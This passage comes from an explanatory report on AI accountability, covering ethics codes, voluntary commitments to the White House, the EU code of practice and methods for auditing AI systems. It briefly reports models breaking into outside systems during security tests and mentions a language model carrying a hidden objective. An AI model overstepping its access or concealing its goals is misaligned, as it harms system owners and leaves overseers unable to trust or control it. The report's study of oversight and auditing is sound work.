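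Medical accountability can also be very slow. The anaesthetist Stephen Bolsin began raising concerns about deaths among children after heart surgery in Bristol around 1990, but the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, did not strike off the surgeon James Wisheart until 1998. Still, the council could end a career over conduct that the hospital's managers had tolerated, and no organisation has that power over a software developer. This lack of sanctions seems harder to compensate for than divided loyalties or a short history, which sanctions can offset.

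### An experiment with the ACM's code

In *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether a code can work without sanctions, by reminding people of what they already believe, and found no effect. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each involving an ethical decision at work, and asked what they would do. They explicitly told some participants to consider the ACM's code, which the society had just updated for the first time since 1992, and compared their answers with those of a control group.

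The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. If half of the 168 participants saw the code and a question had two possible answers, the researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 71% in the share choosing the ethical option, but would probably have missed a rise to 60%. Some of the control group may also have known the code already. People answering a questionnaire have no deadline or manager pressing them, so there may have been little temptation for the code to counteract.

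The study is therefore evidence against the hope that people will make different decisions because they have just read a page of principles. A company relies on that hope when it argues that it is trustworthy because all its developers have read and signed a code. The experiment is less relevant to a code that managers enforce, or that an employee can quote to a manager in a dispute, because the participants had no manager and were not in a dispute.

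### The 2023 promises to the White House

Companies have also made promises directly to governments. In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and eight more joined in September. According to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), these included testing products internally and externally before release, investing in cybersecurity, labelling AI-generated content and sharing information about risks. Apple joined in 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

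Jennifer Wang and colleagues examined how well the companies had kept these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke the eight commitments into detailed criteria and scored each company on its public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief could use to run a copy of it. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

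A company that scored zero may still have excellent security for its weights, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of it. Some secrecy is sensible, since a full description of the defences would help an attacker. But a company can have an outside specialist test its security, then publish the specialist's name, the standard used and the overall result without helping attackers. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

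The scores also depend on the researchers' own judgement, because the companies had made so few definite promises. For example, they had undertaken to "invest in" cybersecurity, which any spending, however small, would satisfy. Wang and colleagues had to supply the missing thresholds, and a company with a low score can reply that it never agreed to them. Where the July commitments concerned particular models, they covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then on the market. A signatory that never built such a model had little to fulfil under those clauses, so a low score for it means less than the same score for a leading developer.

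Despite those reservations, the study is the best available evidence on whether the companies kept their promises. It found large differences between companies that had signed the same text, so a customer could have learned very little about a company's conduct from its signature alone.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). All the signatories except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft had made those commitments but did not sign the accord.

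*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's two-page text, which sets out four layers of control. Companies should have internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities, alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) and risks, including those from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board of directors should oversee all this and receive the reports.

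This is more specific than the 2023 text in one important way, because each company must bring in an outsider to examine its controls. The accord also contains one promise about results, which is that the companies will work to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that models had reached outside systems during tests. If it happened again, critics could compare the incident with the promise. But a promise to work towards something is hard to break, and the company knows better than anyone what it intended. The public would also usually learn of the incident only if the company or its victim disclosed it.

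The provisions on auditors are much less specific. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments of AI and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. Two signatories could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and outsiders could not tell from the accord which audit was better.

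It is also unclear what the auditor has to find out. Mascellino says the auditor assesses whether the controls work, while a Reuters report in The Straits Times says the auditor assesses whether AI systems work as their designers intended. These are separate questions, because a model might behave well throughout an audit even though the control meant to detect bad behaviour is broken, and a company with good controls might own a model that keeps triggering them.

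The September text gave no dates, but the White House announced some after the companies met the government's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Companies also "will aim to have" a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

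The deadline for hiring auditors is an improvement, because on 1 January anyone can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. But as Stan notes, nothing fixes when the auditors must finish. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, give the auditor nothing to examine until the summer, and still meet every deadline. The order of the dates is also odd, because an audit needs criteria, yet the companies have a month longer to settle their minimum standards than to hire the people who might apply them. They will also write those standards themselves, so a company could pass its audit by setting undemanding ones. The board committee's date is the weakest, because the companies only aim to meet it.

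Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The task force is already something like a forum in Bovens's sense, because it can summon and question the companies. Its power to impose consequences is unclear, and officials who have presented the accord as a success have some reason not to announce that a signatory has broken it.

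The accord sets no consequence for companies that break it, but American law might. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers by breaking its public promises, and it fined TRUSTe on similar grounds. It is uncertain whether the commission would treat a promise made to the president as a promise to consumers. Duball observes that Trump left the commission out when he listed agencies that could deal with bad actors.

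### A signature with a legal use

The European Union has tied its code of practice to a law, the AI Act. The Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can perform many kinds of task. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The Act describes them in broad terms, and the code spells out how to meet them. Independent experts spent months drafting the code, which was published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most powerful models.

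Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind every provider. A signatory can point to the code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must use other adequate means to show the European Commission that it complies, and can expect more questions. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

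Companies therefore have a reason to sign, and the Commission has a reason to check that signatories keep their promises. Several of the promises are specific enough to check. A signatory must keep documentation about each model for ten years after putting it on the market. If one of the most powerful models is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of its weights, the company must send an initial report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. An inspector could establish whether the report was late by comparing its date with the company's emails.

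Other parts of the code let the company set the threshold. Providers of the most powerful models must write down what level of risk they consider acceptable and how they will decide whether a model exceeds it. A company could accept a high level of risk, but it would have to choose that level in advance and defend it to the Commission, which a bare promise to be safe would not require. Much of the evidence goes only to the Commission, so the public may see a summary but has to trust the regulator for the rest.

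Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Refusals suggest that a code has some content, since a company has little reason to turn down a promise that wouldn't change what it does. They don't show that a refuser's models are less safe. Meta is still bound by the Act, and its objection could be correct. But a customer can ask why a company declined a particular commitment. That question didn't arise at the White House, where all six companies signed the same two pages.

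### What a vague code can still do

A broad principle can be useful even before anyone has attached a number to it, because people inside and outside a company can quote it when they object to a decision. The company then has to explain itself or look hypocritical. In the best-known case, thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against a contract to analyse footage from military drones. The company responded with a set of AI principles that included a pledge not to build weapons. Later that year it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit those principles. In 2024 nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, cited the principles in a letter asking the company to end its military contracts.

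The letter failed, according to *Time*, and in February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons. This history supports both sides of the argument. The principles gave employees a standard to cite and seem to have influenced at least one large decision, but Google could delete them when they became inconvenient. Outsiders learned of the change because newspapers around the world reported the deletion. A company that had never made the pledge could have changed its policy without anyone noticing. The pledge on weapons was also one of Google's more definite principles. Employees would have found it harder to hold the company to the one that asked AI to "be socially beneficial".

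Broad principles also cover cases that specific commitments miss, as lawyers know from the choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is easy to enforce, but it does not cover a driver who keeps to it in thick fog. A duty to drive carefully does. The commitment on job applicants in the table above does not mention age or disability, so a company could keep to it even if its program rejected everyone over 50. The company would break a promise only if it had also promised to treat applicants fairly.

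A vague code does harm if it takes the place of regulation, as TRUSTe's founders hoped their seal would. Duball describes the 2026 accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose. But a voluntary text can also make later legislation easier. The accord's signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", and legislators who want to do so can now quote that statement to the companies.

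A company that wants both advantages can state the principle, list specific commitments under it, and say that meeting the commitments does not excuse a breach of the principle. It can also promise to announce any change to the code 90 days before it takes effect, so that employees and customers can object while the old code still applies.

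## Planning and carrying out an audit

People use the word "audit" for anything from a morning's testing by a product's own engineers to a two-year investigation by outsiders, so a company can promise a yearly audit without committing itself to much. Anyone who commissions an audit or reads an audit report has to find out what the auditors examined, what they compared it with, and who must act on the result.

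### What counts as an audit

An audit assesses a named system or organisation against stated criteria so that others can hold a person or company to account. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, also require the assessors to be independent, meaning that they work separately from the team that built the system, though they may have the same employer.

This definition excludes measuring bias in a model that researchers trained for the experiment, because nobody uses the model and so there is no target. It also excludes reporting that a program is 91% accurate without having decided how accurate it needs to be, because there are no criteria.

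A test measures how a system performs. For example, a hospital might run 1,000 stored X-rays through a diagnostic program and count the tumours it misses. An auditor would also judge whether that count is acceptable and report to someone who can act on it. An impact assessment is a forecast of whom a system might affect and how, which a company or public body usually writes before it starts using the system. An inspection is a check by an official with a legal right to enter and see records, often without warning, as when a hygiene inspector visits a restaurant. The inspector may see only what is there that day. An auditor without legal powers depends more on the company's cooperation, but may have months to trace how the company reached its decisions.

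The word "audit" is used in different ways, however. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a report from the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, distinguishes an audit from an "assessment", which checks a company only against its own goals. Companies that settle privacy cases with the US Federal Trade Commission often have to get assessments from outside firms. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against it several times during the same period, and some of those rulings suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law.

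That distinction seems too strict, because it would mean nobody could audit a company against its own code. An outsider who checks whether women's shortlisting rate stayed at 80% of men's can catch the company breaking its promise, even though the company chose the figure. But readers need to know who wrote the criteria, because a company that sets its own can make them easy to meet.

The word "internal" also causes confusion. It usually describes a first-party audit, which an organisation carries out on itself, while a third-party audit is done by a body that neither built nor uses the system. Birhane and colleagues, however, use "internal" for any auditor who has a contract with the company, which would include an outside consultancy it hires.

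### Naming the target and fixing the criteria

An auditor names the target, fixes the criteria, collects evidence, tests the system, reports, obtains a response and checks again later. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes most of these steps for a first-party audit done before a product launches. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google. They call their procedure SMACTR, after its stages of scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They illustrate it with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients, one wanting a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles and the other a program that screens for child abuse.

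In the scoping stage, the auditors read the product's requirements, ask what the product is for and look at similar products elsewhere. They also write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, so an impact assessment can be part of an audit. "The smile detector" is too vague a description of what is being audited, because the model that recognises smiles might work perfectly in a booth that stores images of customers' faces without their permission. An auditor who looked only at the model would miss this. The record should identify the version of the model, the product around it, the people who will use it and the purpose.

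The auditors then identify who works on the product and interview them. Interviews can uncover problems missing from the documents, such as choices by two teams that are sensible separately but harmful together. The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering in which a team asks how a design could fail and what would follow. The booth might not work for autistic customers, or for people from cultures where people are expected to look serious in photographs. A false alarm from the child-abuse program could lead officials to separate a family that would have recovered, and a missed case could lead to a child's death. The auditors rank these failures to decide what to test first.

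The consultancy judges both products against its five principles, which include fairness and privacy, but these are too vague to serve as criteria. Raji and colleagues recognise that engineers will ask how close to equal the results for different groups have to be. They suggest borrowing the idea of a tolerable level of risk from safety engineering but do not propose a figure, so anyone who uses their procedure should write one down before testing starts. For the booth, the requirement might be that the camera responds to at least 95% of smiles in every age group. Otherwise, an auditor who sees a result of 91% will find it easy to set the threshold at 90%.

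### Collecting evidence and testing

The auditors next check which documents exist. A model card describes a model's purpose and how well it performs for different groups of people. A datasheet records where a dataset came from and whom it covers. If a document is missing, the auditors may write it themselves or have the product team do it. They should label it as a reconstruction, since people who describe their decisions months later tend to make them look more orderly than they were.

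The consultancy trains its smile detector on CelebA, a real collection of celebrity photographs. According to the datasheet, only 22.1% of the faces belong to people over 46, so the auditors have reason to test the booth on older customers. The datasheet also lists 85.8% of the faces as darker-skinned and 14.2% as lighter-skinned. These figures are almost certainly swapped, because most of the celebrities are light-skinned. An auditor who relied on them without looking at the photographs would focus on the wrong group of customers.

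In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail. They test the smile detector on images designed to confuse it. For the child-abuse program, they can enter invented families that differ only in details associated with race or income, and see whether the risk score changes. These tests can uncover rare and serious faults, but they don't show how common the faults are in ordinary use. To measure that, the auditors need a sample that resembles the real users and includes enough people from each group. They should keep the inputs, the outputs and the system's version number so that others can repeat the work.

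### Reporting, getting a response and going back

The auditors rate each risk high, medium or low according to how likely and how severe it is, and compare the results with the criteria. They write a summary report and work with the engineers on a plan to fix the problems they found. For the photo booth, the consultancy might retrain the model on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off until the customer agrees to it on the screen. It might have to cancel the child-abuse program.

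It is important that an audit can lead to cancellation, because a favourable report from auditors who approve everything is as uninformative to a company's directors as a lax certifier's seal. Directors can ask which products the auditors have stopped or delayed, and why.

Someone with the authority to act should respond to each finding separately, either accepting it and giving a date for the repair or rejecting it and explaining why. The system's developers should be able to correct factual mistakes in a draft report, but not remove findings they dislike.

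SMACTR is weakest on follow-up. Raji and colleagues also recommend testing products after launch, but their five stages end with a plan and a report, and none has the auditors return to retest the system. An audit plan should set a date for a retest and list events that would bring it forward, such as a new version of the model or its sale to a different kind of customer. The auditors should then use new test cases, because engineers may have adjusted the system until it passed the old ones.

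### What only an outsider can add

A company's own auditors can see training data, unfinished models and colleagues' notes, and they can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix. Outside auditors often see only a product's outputs and start work after the product has harmed someone, though some get much better access.

But Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest with the target of the audit", and warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. Internal auditors can also lose their jobs. Two of Raji's co-authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led Google's AI ethics team. Both had left by February 2021, after a dispute over a research paper that criticised large language models. Google said that Gebru had resigned, which she denied, and it dismissed Mitchell for what it called breaches of its code of conduct. Although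 the disputed paper was not an audit, an internal auditor with unwelcome findings is in much the same position.

An outside auditor can also choose criteria the company would not have chosen, compare the company with its competitors and publish the results. Companies rarely publish what their internal teams find about particular products, according to Birhane and colleagues. An internal audit may therefore pass O'Neill's first test of accountability, by making a company more trustworthy, but fail her second, which is to help customers decide whether to trust it. Internal and external audits work best together, because the internal team's documents give an outsider something to check.

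Birhane and colleagues examined 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, law firms, regulators and others, for evidence that the audits had led to change. The effect of the academic audits was often unclear. Those that publicly criticised a named target, and that journalists, activists or regulators then took up, tended to produce the most visible changes. Among the non-academic audits, they credit the British legal non-profit Foxglove with helping to reverse the use of an algorithm that graded A-level students in 2020 and to halt one that sorted visa applications for the Home Office. This evidence is somewhat biased towards public audits, because researchers cannot count the faults that companies quietly fix after internal audits.

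### A hiring audit in numbers

Suppose an auditor examines a program that selected 60 of 200 men (30%) and 36 of 180 women (20%) for interview. Dividing the lower selection rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.67, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. New York City requires employers who use certain hiring software to publish such ratios.

With somewhat different applicants, the ratio would have come out differently. If the program selects *a* of *m* women and *b* of *n* men, the auditor can estimate the uncertainty in two steps:

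s = √(1/a − 1/m + 1/b − 1/n)

95% interval = ratio × e^(−1.96s) to ratio × e^(+1.96s)

Here *s* is the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm, which measures how much the logarithm would vary from sample to sample. Statisticians use the logarithm because half and double are equally far from 1 on a logarithmic scale. With these figures, s = √(1/36 − 1/180 + 1/60 − 1/200), or about 0.184, and e^(1.96 × 0.184) is about 1.43. Dividing and multiplying 0.67 by 1.43 gives an interval from about 0.46 to 0.96.

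The interval includes 0.8, so the auditor cannot tell from this sample whether the program's true ratio is below 0.8. But the whole interval is below 1, which is reasonable evidence that the program selects women at a lower rate than men. With the same selection rates, the auditor would need about four times as many applicants (800 men and 720 women) to bring the upper end of the interval just under 0.8. Even then, if the true ratio were 0.67, the upper end would be above 0.8 by chance about half the time.

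The auditor needs the interval to judge how the program would treat future applicants. If the company promised that this quarter's selections would have a ratio of at least 0.8, the auditor can find that it broke the promise without using the interval, because the ratio was 0.67.

The rule lost official support in 2026. On 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the federal guidelines containing it rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The government's personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work, planned to rescind its own version and expected to take final action in November, according to the National Law Review. But the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away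 From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion does not have the force of law. Employers can still face claims over practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. An auditor can keep using 0.8 as a threshold, but should explain the choice instead of presenting it as settled federal policy.

The ratio also doesn't measure how well the program chooses people. A lottery would have a true ratio of exactly 1 but give the employer no information about the applicants. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the commission, argues that the question to ask of any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires (Burrows 2026, *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*). To check this, an auditor would need evidence about the work, such as how the people selected went on to perform.

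Older women, or any other combined group, can do badly even when the ratios for women and for older people are both good. Suppose 100 younger men, 100 older men, 100 younger women and 100 older women apply. The program selects 40 of the younger men, 20 of the older men, 20 of the younger women and 40 of the older women. Men and women both have a selection rate of 30%, as do younger and older applicants, so both ratios are 1. Yet the program selects younger women at half the rate of younger men. Ratios calculated from applications also leave out people whom the advertisement discouraged from applying.

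### What happened to the companies that auditors named

Gender Shades, an audit that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018, compared groups defined by both skin color and gender. It tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. On photographs of members of parliaments, all three programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the paper, with the names removed, about seven weeks before the results became public. This followed a custom in computer security, where researchers who find a flaw give the company some time to respond but publish in any case.

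In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). In the table, the gap is the difference in percentage points between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

| Company | Named in first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
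|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos still had gaps about as large as the named companies' had been a year earlier.

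This is good evidence that the named companies improved, but weaker evidence that the audit caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs in 2017, so they may have been improving too. There were only five companies, and the named ones may already have been working on better versions. Still, IBM and Microsoft mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, so the audit probably played some part.

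Amazon's later results fit the same pattern. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested three companies' programs on photographs of 80 celebrities in October 2019. Raji and Buolamwini had already named Amazon publicly, and its gap in recognising gender was 0.5 points, compared with 0.25 for Microsoft and 19.1 for Clarifai, which no earlier audit had named. But when the programs guessed people's ages, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points. The companies had improved at the task on which auditors had publicly tested them, much as schools in O'Neill's example improve their position in a league table.

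IBM's response shows why it helps to have an outsider measure error rates. IBM ran its own version of the audit on its new program and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers the program gave with at least 99% confidence, whereas Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer.

These results are historical and are not evidence about products on sale now. IBM left the facial recognition market in June 2020, and Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on sales to police in the same month.

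### Meeting the standard without serving its purpose

Auditors sometimes work to a published standard, which ought to make their verdicts easier to compare. American forensic laboratories have one for testing software that interprets mixtures of DNA, such as the DNA on a shoe that several people have handled. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence would be if the suspect had contributed to the mixture than if an unknown person had. The standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published the standard, ASB 018, in 2020. A laboratory has to test the software before using it in criminal cases, and one of the standard's main aims is to establish the kinds of sample for which the software is reliable.

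In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) compared five audit reports from four laboratories with the standard. The reports covered STRmix, one of the two leading programs. They concluded that a reader could interpret all five as compliant, even though none of the laboratories used the failures it observed to rule out any kind of sample.

The program's answer depends partly on the analyst, who has to estimate how many people contributed to the mixture. In one of New York's audits, analysts guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. But laboratories in Maryland and Palm Beach gave the program the true number, which an analyst in a real case would not know. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well the program and the analyst would do together.

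All five audits tested accuracy only on DNA from one person, the easiest case, although the standard also describes simple two-person mixtures as suitable. Maryland's laboratory used a single four-person sample to test whether the program gave consistent answers when run repeatedly. In its other tests, the program wrongly identified up to 1.3% of non-contributors as contributors to a sample (false positives) and missed up to 16% of actual contributors. The laboratory concluded that the program had performed "as expected", but it had not stated what error rates it would accept. New York's laboratory wrote that some false positives were "not a failure of STRmix".

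ASB 018 requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate of the number of contributors, but a laboratory can do both in a short paragraph. The standard describes testing as a way to find the software's limitations, but does not require laboratories to list any they find. A better clause would require laboratories to name the kinds of sample they intend to analyse, set a maximum error rate for each before testing, and not use the software on any kind whose error rate exceeds that maximum.

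Some federal courts have excluded the software's results because a sample fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested successfully. A defence lawyer cannot easily argue for exclusion on that ground if the laboratory never set a range. In another case, a court treated compliance with standards including ASB 018 as a reason to admit the results.

Jin and colleagues read the standard as permissively as they could, and a strict assessor might have failed some of the audits. Only Maryland claimed compliance in its report, and three of the five reports came out before the standard did. About 90 American laboratories use STRmix, so five reports may not be typical. The study also doesn't show that STRmix gives wrong answers in court. But the three early reports strengthen the criticism of the standard, because if laboratories could meet ASB 018 with work they had done before it existed,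 compliance is poor evidence that a laboratory has done anything better than usual.

### Recognising audit washing

Audit washing means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look sound. For example, a company that sells hiring software could truthfully advertise that independent experts had audited its product for bias, even if they had checked only one ratio on an old version. The German Marshall Fund recommends asking who conducted an audit, what they examined, why they did it and how.

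A customer of the hiring software would first ask who the experts were, whether they had ever worked on the product and who paid them. Even a reassuring name on a report may not show who did the testing. Jin and colleagues found signs that STRmix's developers had carried out some or all of the testing for at least one of the laboratories. According to a memo at the start of that laboratory's report, the developers had submitted the results.

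Next the customer would ask whether the experts tested the version now on sale or an earlier one, and whether they tested the program alone or together with the recruiters who use it. An employer in Germany learns little from an audit that used only American applicants. A careful report also lists what the auditors left out, such as age or disability.

Asking how the auditors worked means finding out where their criteria and test cases came from, and whether they set the threshold before seeing the results. IBM and the outside auditors got very different error rates for the same program because they counted different answers. A customer who saw only IBM's figure would have had to ask about the method to discover this.

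Asking why an audit is being done partly means asking what it is supposed to change. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) similarly argues that accountability requires a stated problem and a goal as well as a measurement. Facebook's civil rights audit shows what can happen when nobody has decided what to do about a bad result. Under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, the company commissioned the audit in 2018 from a team led by Laura Murphy, formerly of the American Civil Liberties Union. The team's 89-page final report, released in July 2020, described some of Facebook's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, then the company's chief operating officer, replied that Facebook would adopt more of the proposals but not all.

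The auditors severely criticised Facebook, their client, in public. But Facebook had not committed to act on their findings, so it could take credit for inviting scrutiny and then choose which recommendations to follow. Britain's data protection regulator had more power when it investigated TikTok's use of children's data, because it could impose a fine, which it did in 2023. Even without a regulator's involvement, a company can promise before an audit to publish the full report, answer every finding by a fixed date and withdraw the product if it fails a particular test. If it will not promise any of these, customers should ask how it would respond to a bad result.

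## Giving the auditor enough access

A careful auditor can still pass a faulty program if the company shows them too little. For example, if a diagnostic program works well on adults but badly on children, and the company lets the auditor test it only on X-rays of adults, the auditor may miss the fault. Anyone who relies on the report needs to know what the auditor saw, and what they asked for but did not get.

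### What a company can give an auditor

Auditors may need records, people and resources as well as access to the model, though discussions of access usually concern how far an auditor can see into the model. With black-box access, the auditor enters inputs and sees only the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the internal workings, such as the numbers that each layer of a neural network passes to the next. Grey-box access lies between them. For a program that reads X-rays, it might include the raw score for each image as well as the final answer.

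| What the company provides | What an auditor could learn about a program that reads X-rays |
|---|---|
| Outputs | How many tumours it misses on X-rays the auditor has chosen |
| Internal workings | Whether it responds to the tumour or to a hospital's label in the corner of the image |
| Data | Whether the developers tested it on the same patients they trained it on |
| Computing power | Whether faults too rare to appear in 1,000 X-rays appear in a million |
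| Documents and logs | Whether engineers recorded a fault before launch |
| Staff interviews | Why the company launched anyway, and which other documents to ask for |
| Time | Whether a surprising result holds up when the auditor repeats the test |

Auditors with internal access to a system can find faults they would otherwise miss. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which teams looked for an objective hidden in a language model. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, while a team that could only query the model did not.

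Documents can help even when they contain only the company's own answers. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR still had to take OpenAI's word for them, but a company risks more by giving a specific false answer in writing than by saying nothing.

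### Why companies hold back

Companies refuse access mainly to protect trade secrets, privacy and security. Goyal and colleagues point out that someone who can only query a model may still be able to work out parts of its design, extract some of its training data or train a cheaper imitation on its answers. Training data and chat logs can contain personal information. A full account of a model's defences would help anyone trying to get past them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work.

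These are stronger reasons for keeping information from the public than for keeping it from an auditor. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to attack their computer systems. They suggest that a company could show its most sensitive material to only some members of an audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share. The auditors would then have to decide whether to trust the summary, which would be difficult if the company had chosen and run the AI.

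In October 2026 Anthropic announced a more generous arrangement, which it calls "employee-like access". Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, including customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

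Anthropic compares METR's researchers to the inspectors regulators station inside the largest banks. But the law requires banks to admit these inspectors, whereas Anthropic chose to invite METR in.

Giving auditors access can also benefit the company. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff came across a set that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). Because they had to hand over a complete set, they found the gap before METR had examined the missed transcripts.

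### Measuring what access is worth

Auditors usually ask for more access and companies usually offer less, with little evidence on how much a given audit needs. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this by simulating three kinds of audit. In each, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to play the auditor, and varied three resources:

- model access, from the final answer alone, to the raw score or word probabilities, to the network's hidden layers (those between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output
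- data, meaning the number of queries
- computing power, meaning the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in the probe.

They trained a probe for each combination of the three, repeated the training 64 times with different random choices, and compared the probes' outputs with the right answers. If two combinations did equally well, a company could in principle offer an auditor either one.

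The first audit estimated a fairness gap. If a bank's program approves 60% of men and 50% of women, for example, the gap is 10 percentage points. The researchers trained 1,650 small programs on invented data and deliberately made some fairer than others. The probe had between 500 and 200,000 parameters and received between 4 and 100 queries, along with the program's answers.

Enlarging the probe reduced its average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the number of queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, adding queries reduced the error by 4 to 10 points. Seeing more of the program's inner layers reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. It makes sense that queries helped more, because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the program's outputs. An auditor who simply compares approval rates for 50 men and 50 women has a standard error of up to 10 points,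 and would need 200 of each to halve it.

### Doctored answers and lies

In the second audit, the researchers simulated a dishonest developer by replacing some of a program's real answers with misleading ones, which the probe had to pick out. They used 1,500 small programs and sent each up to 1,400 queries.

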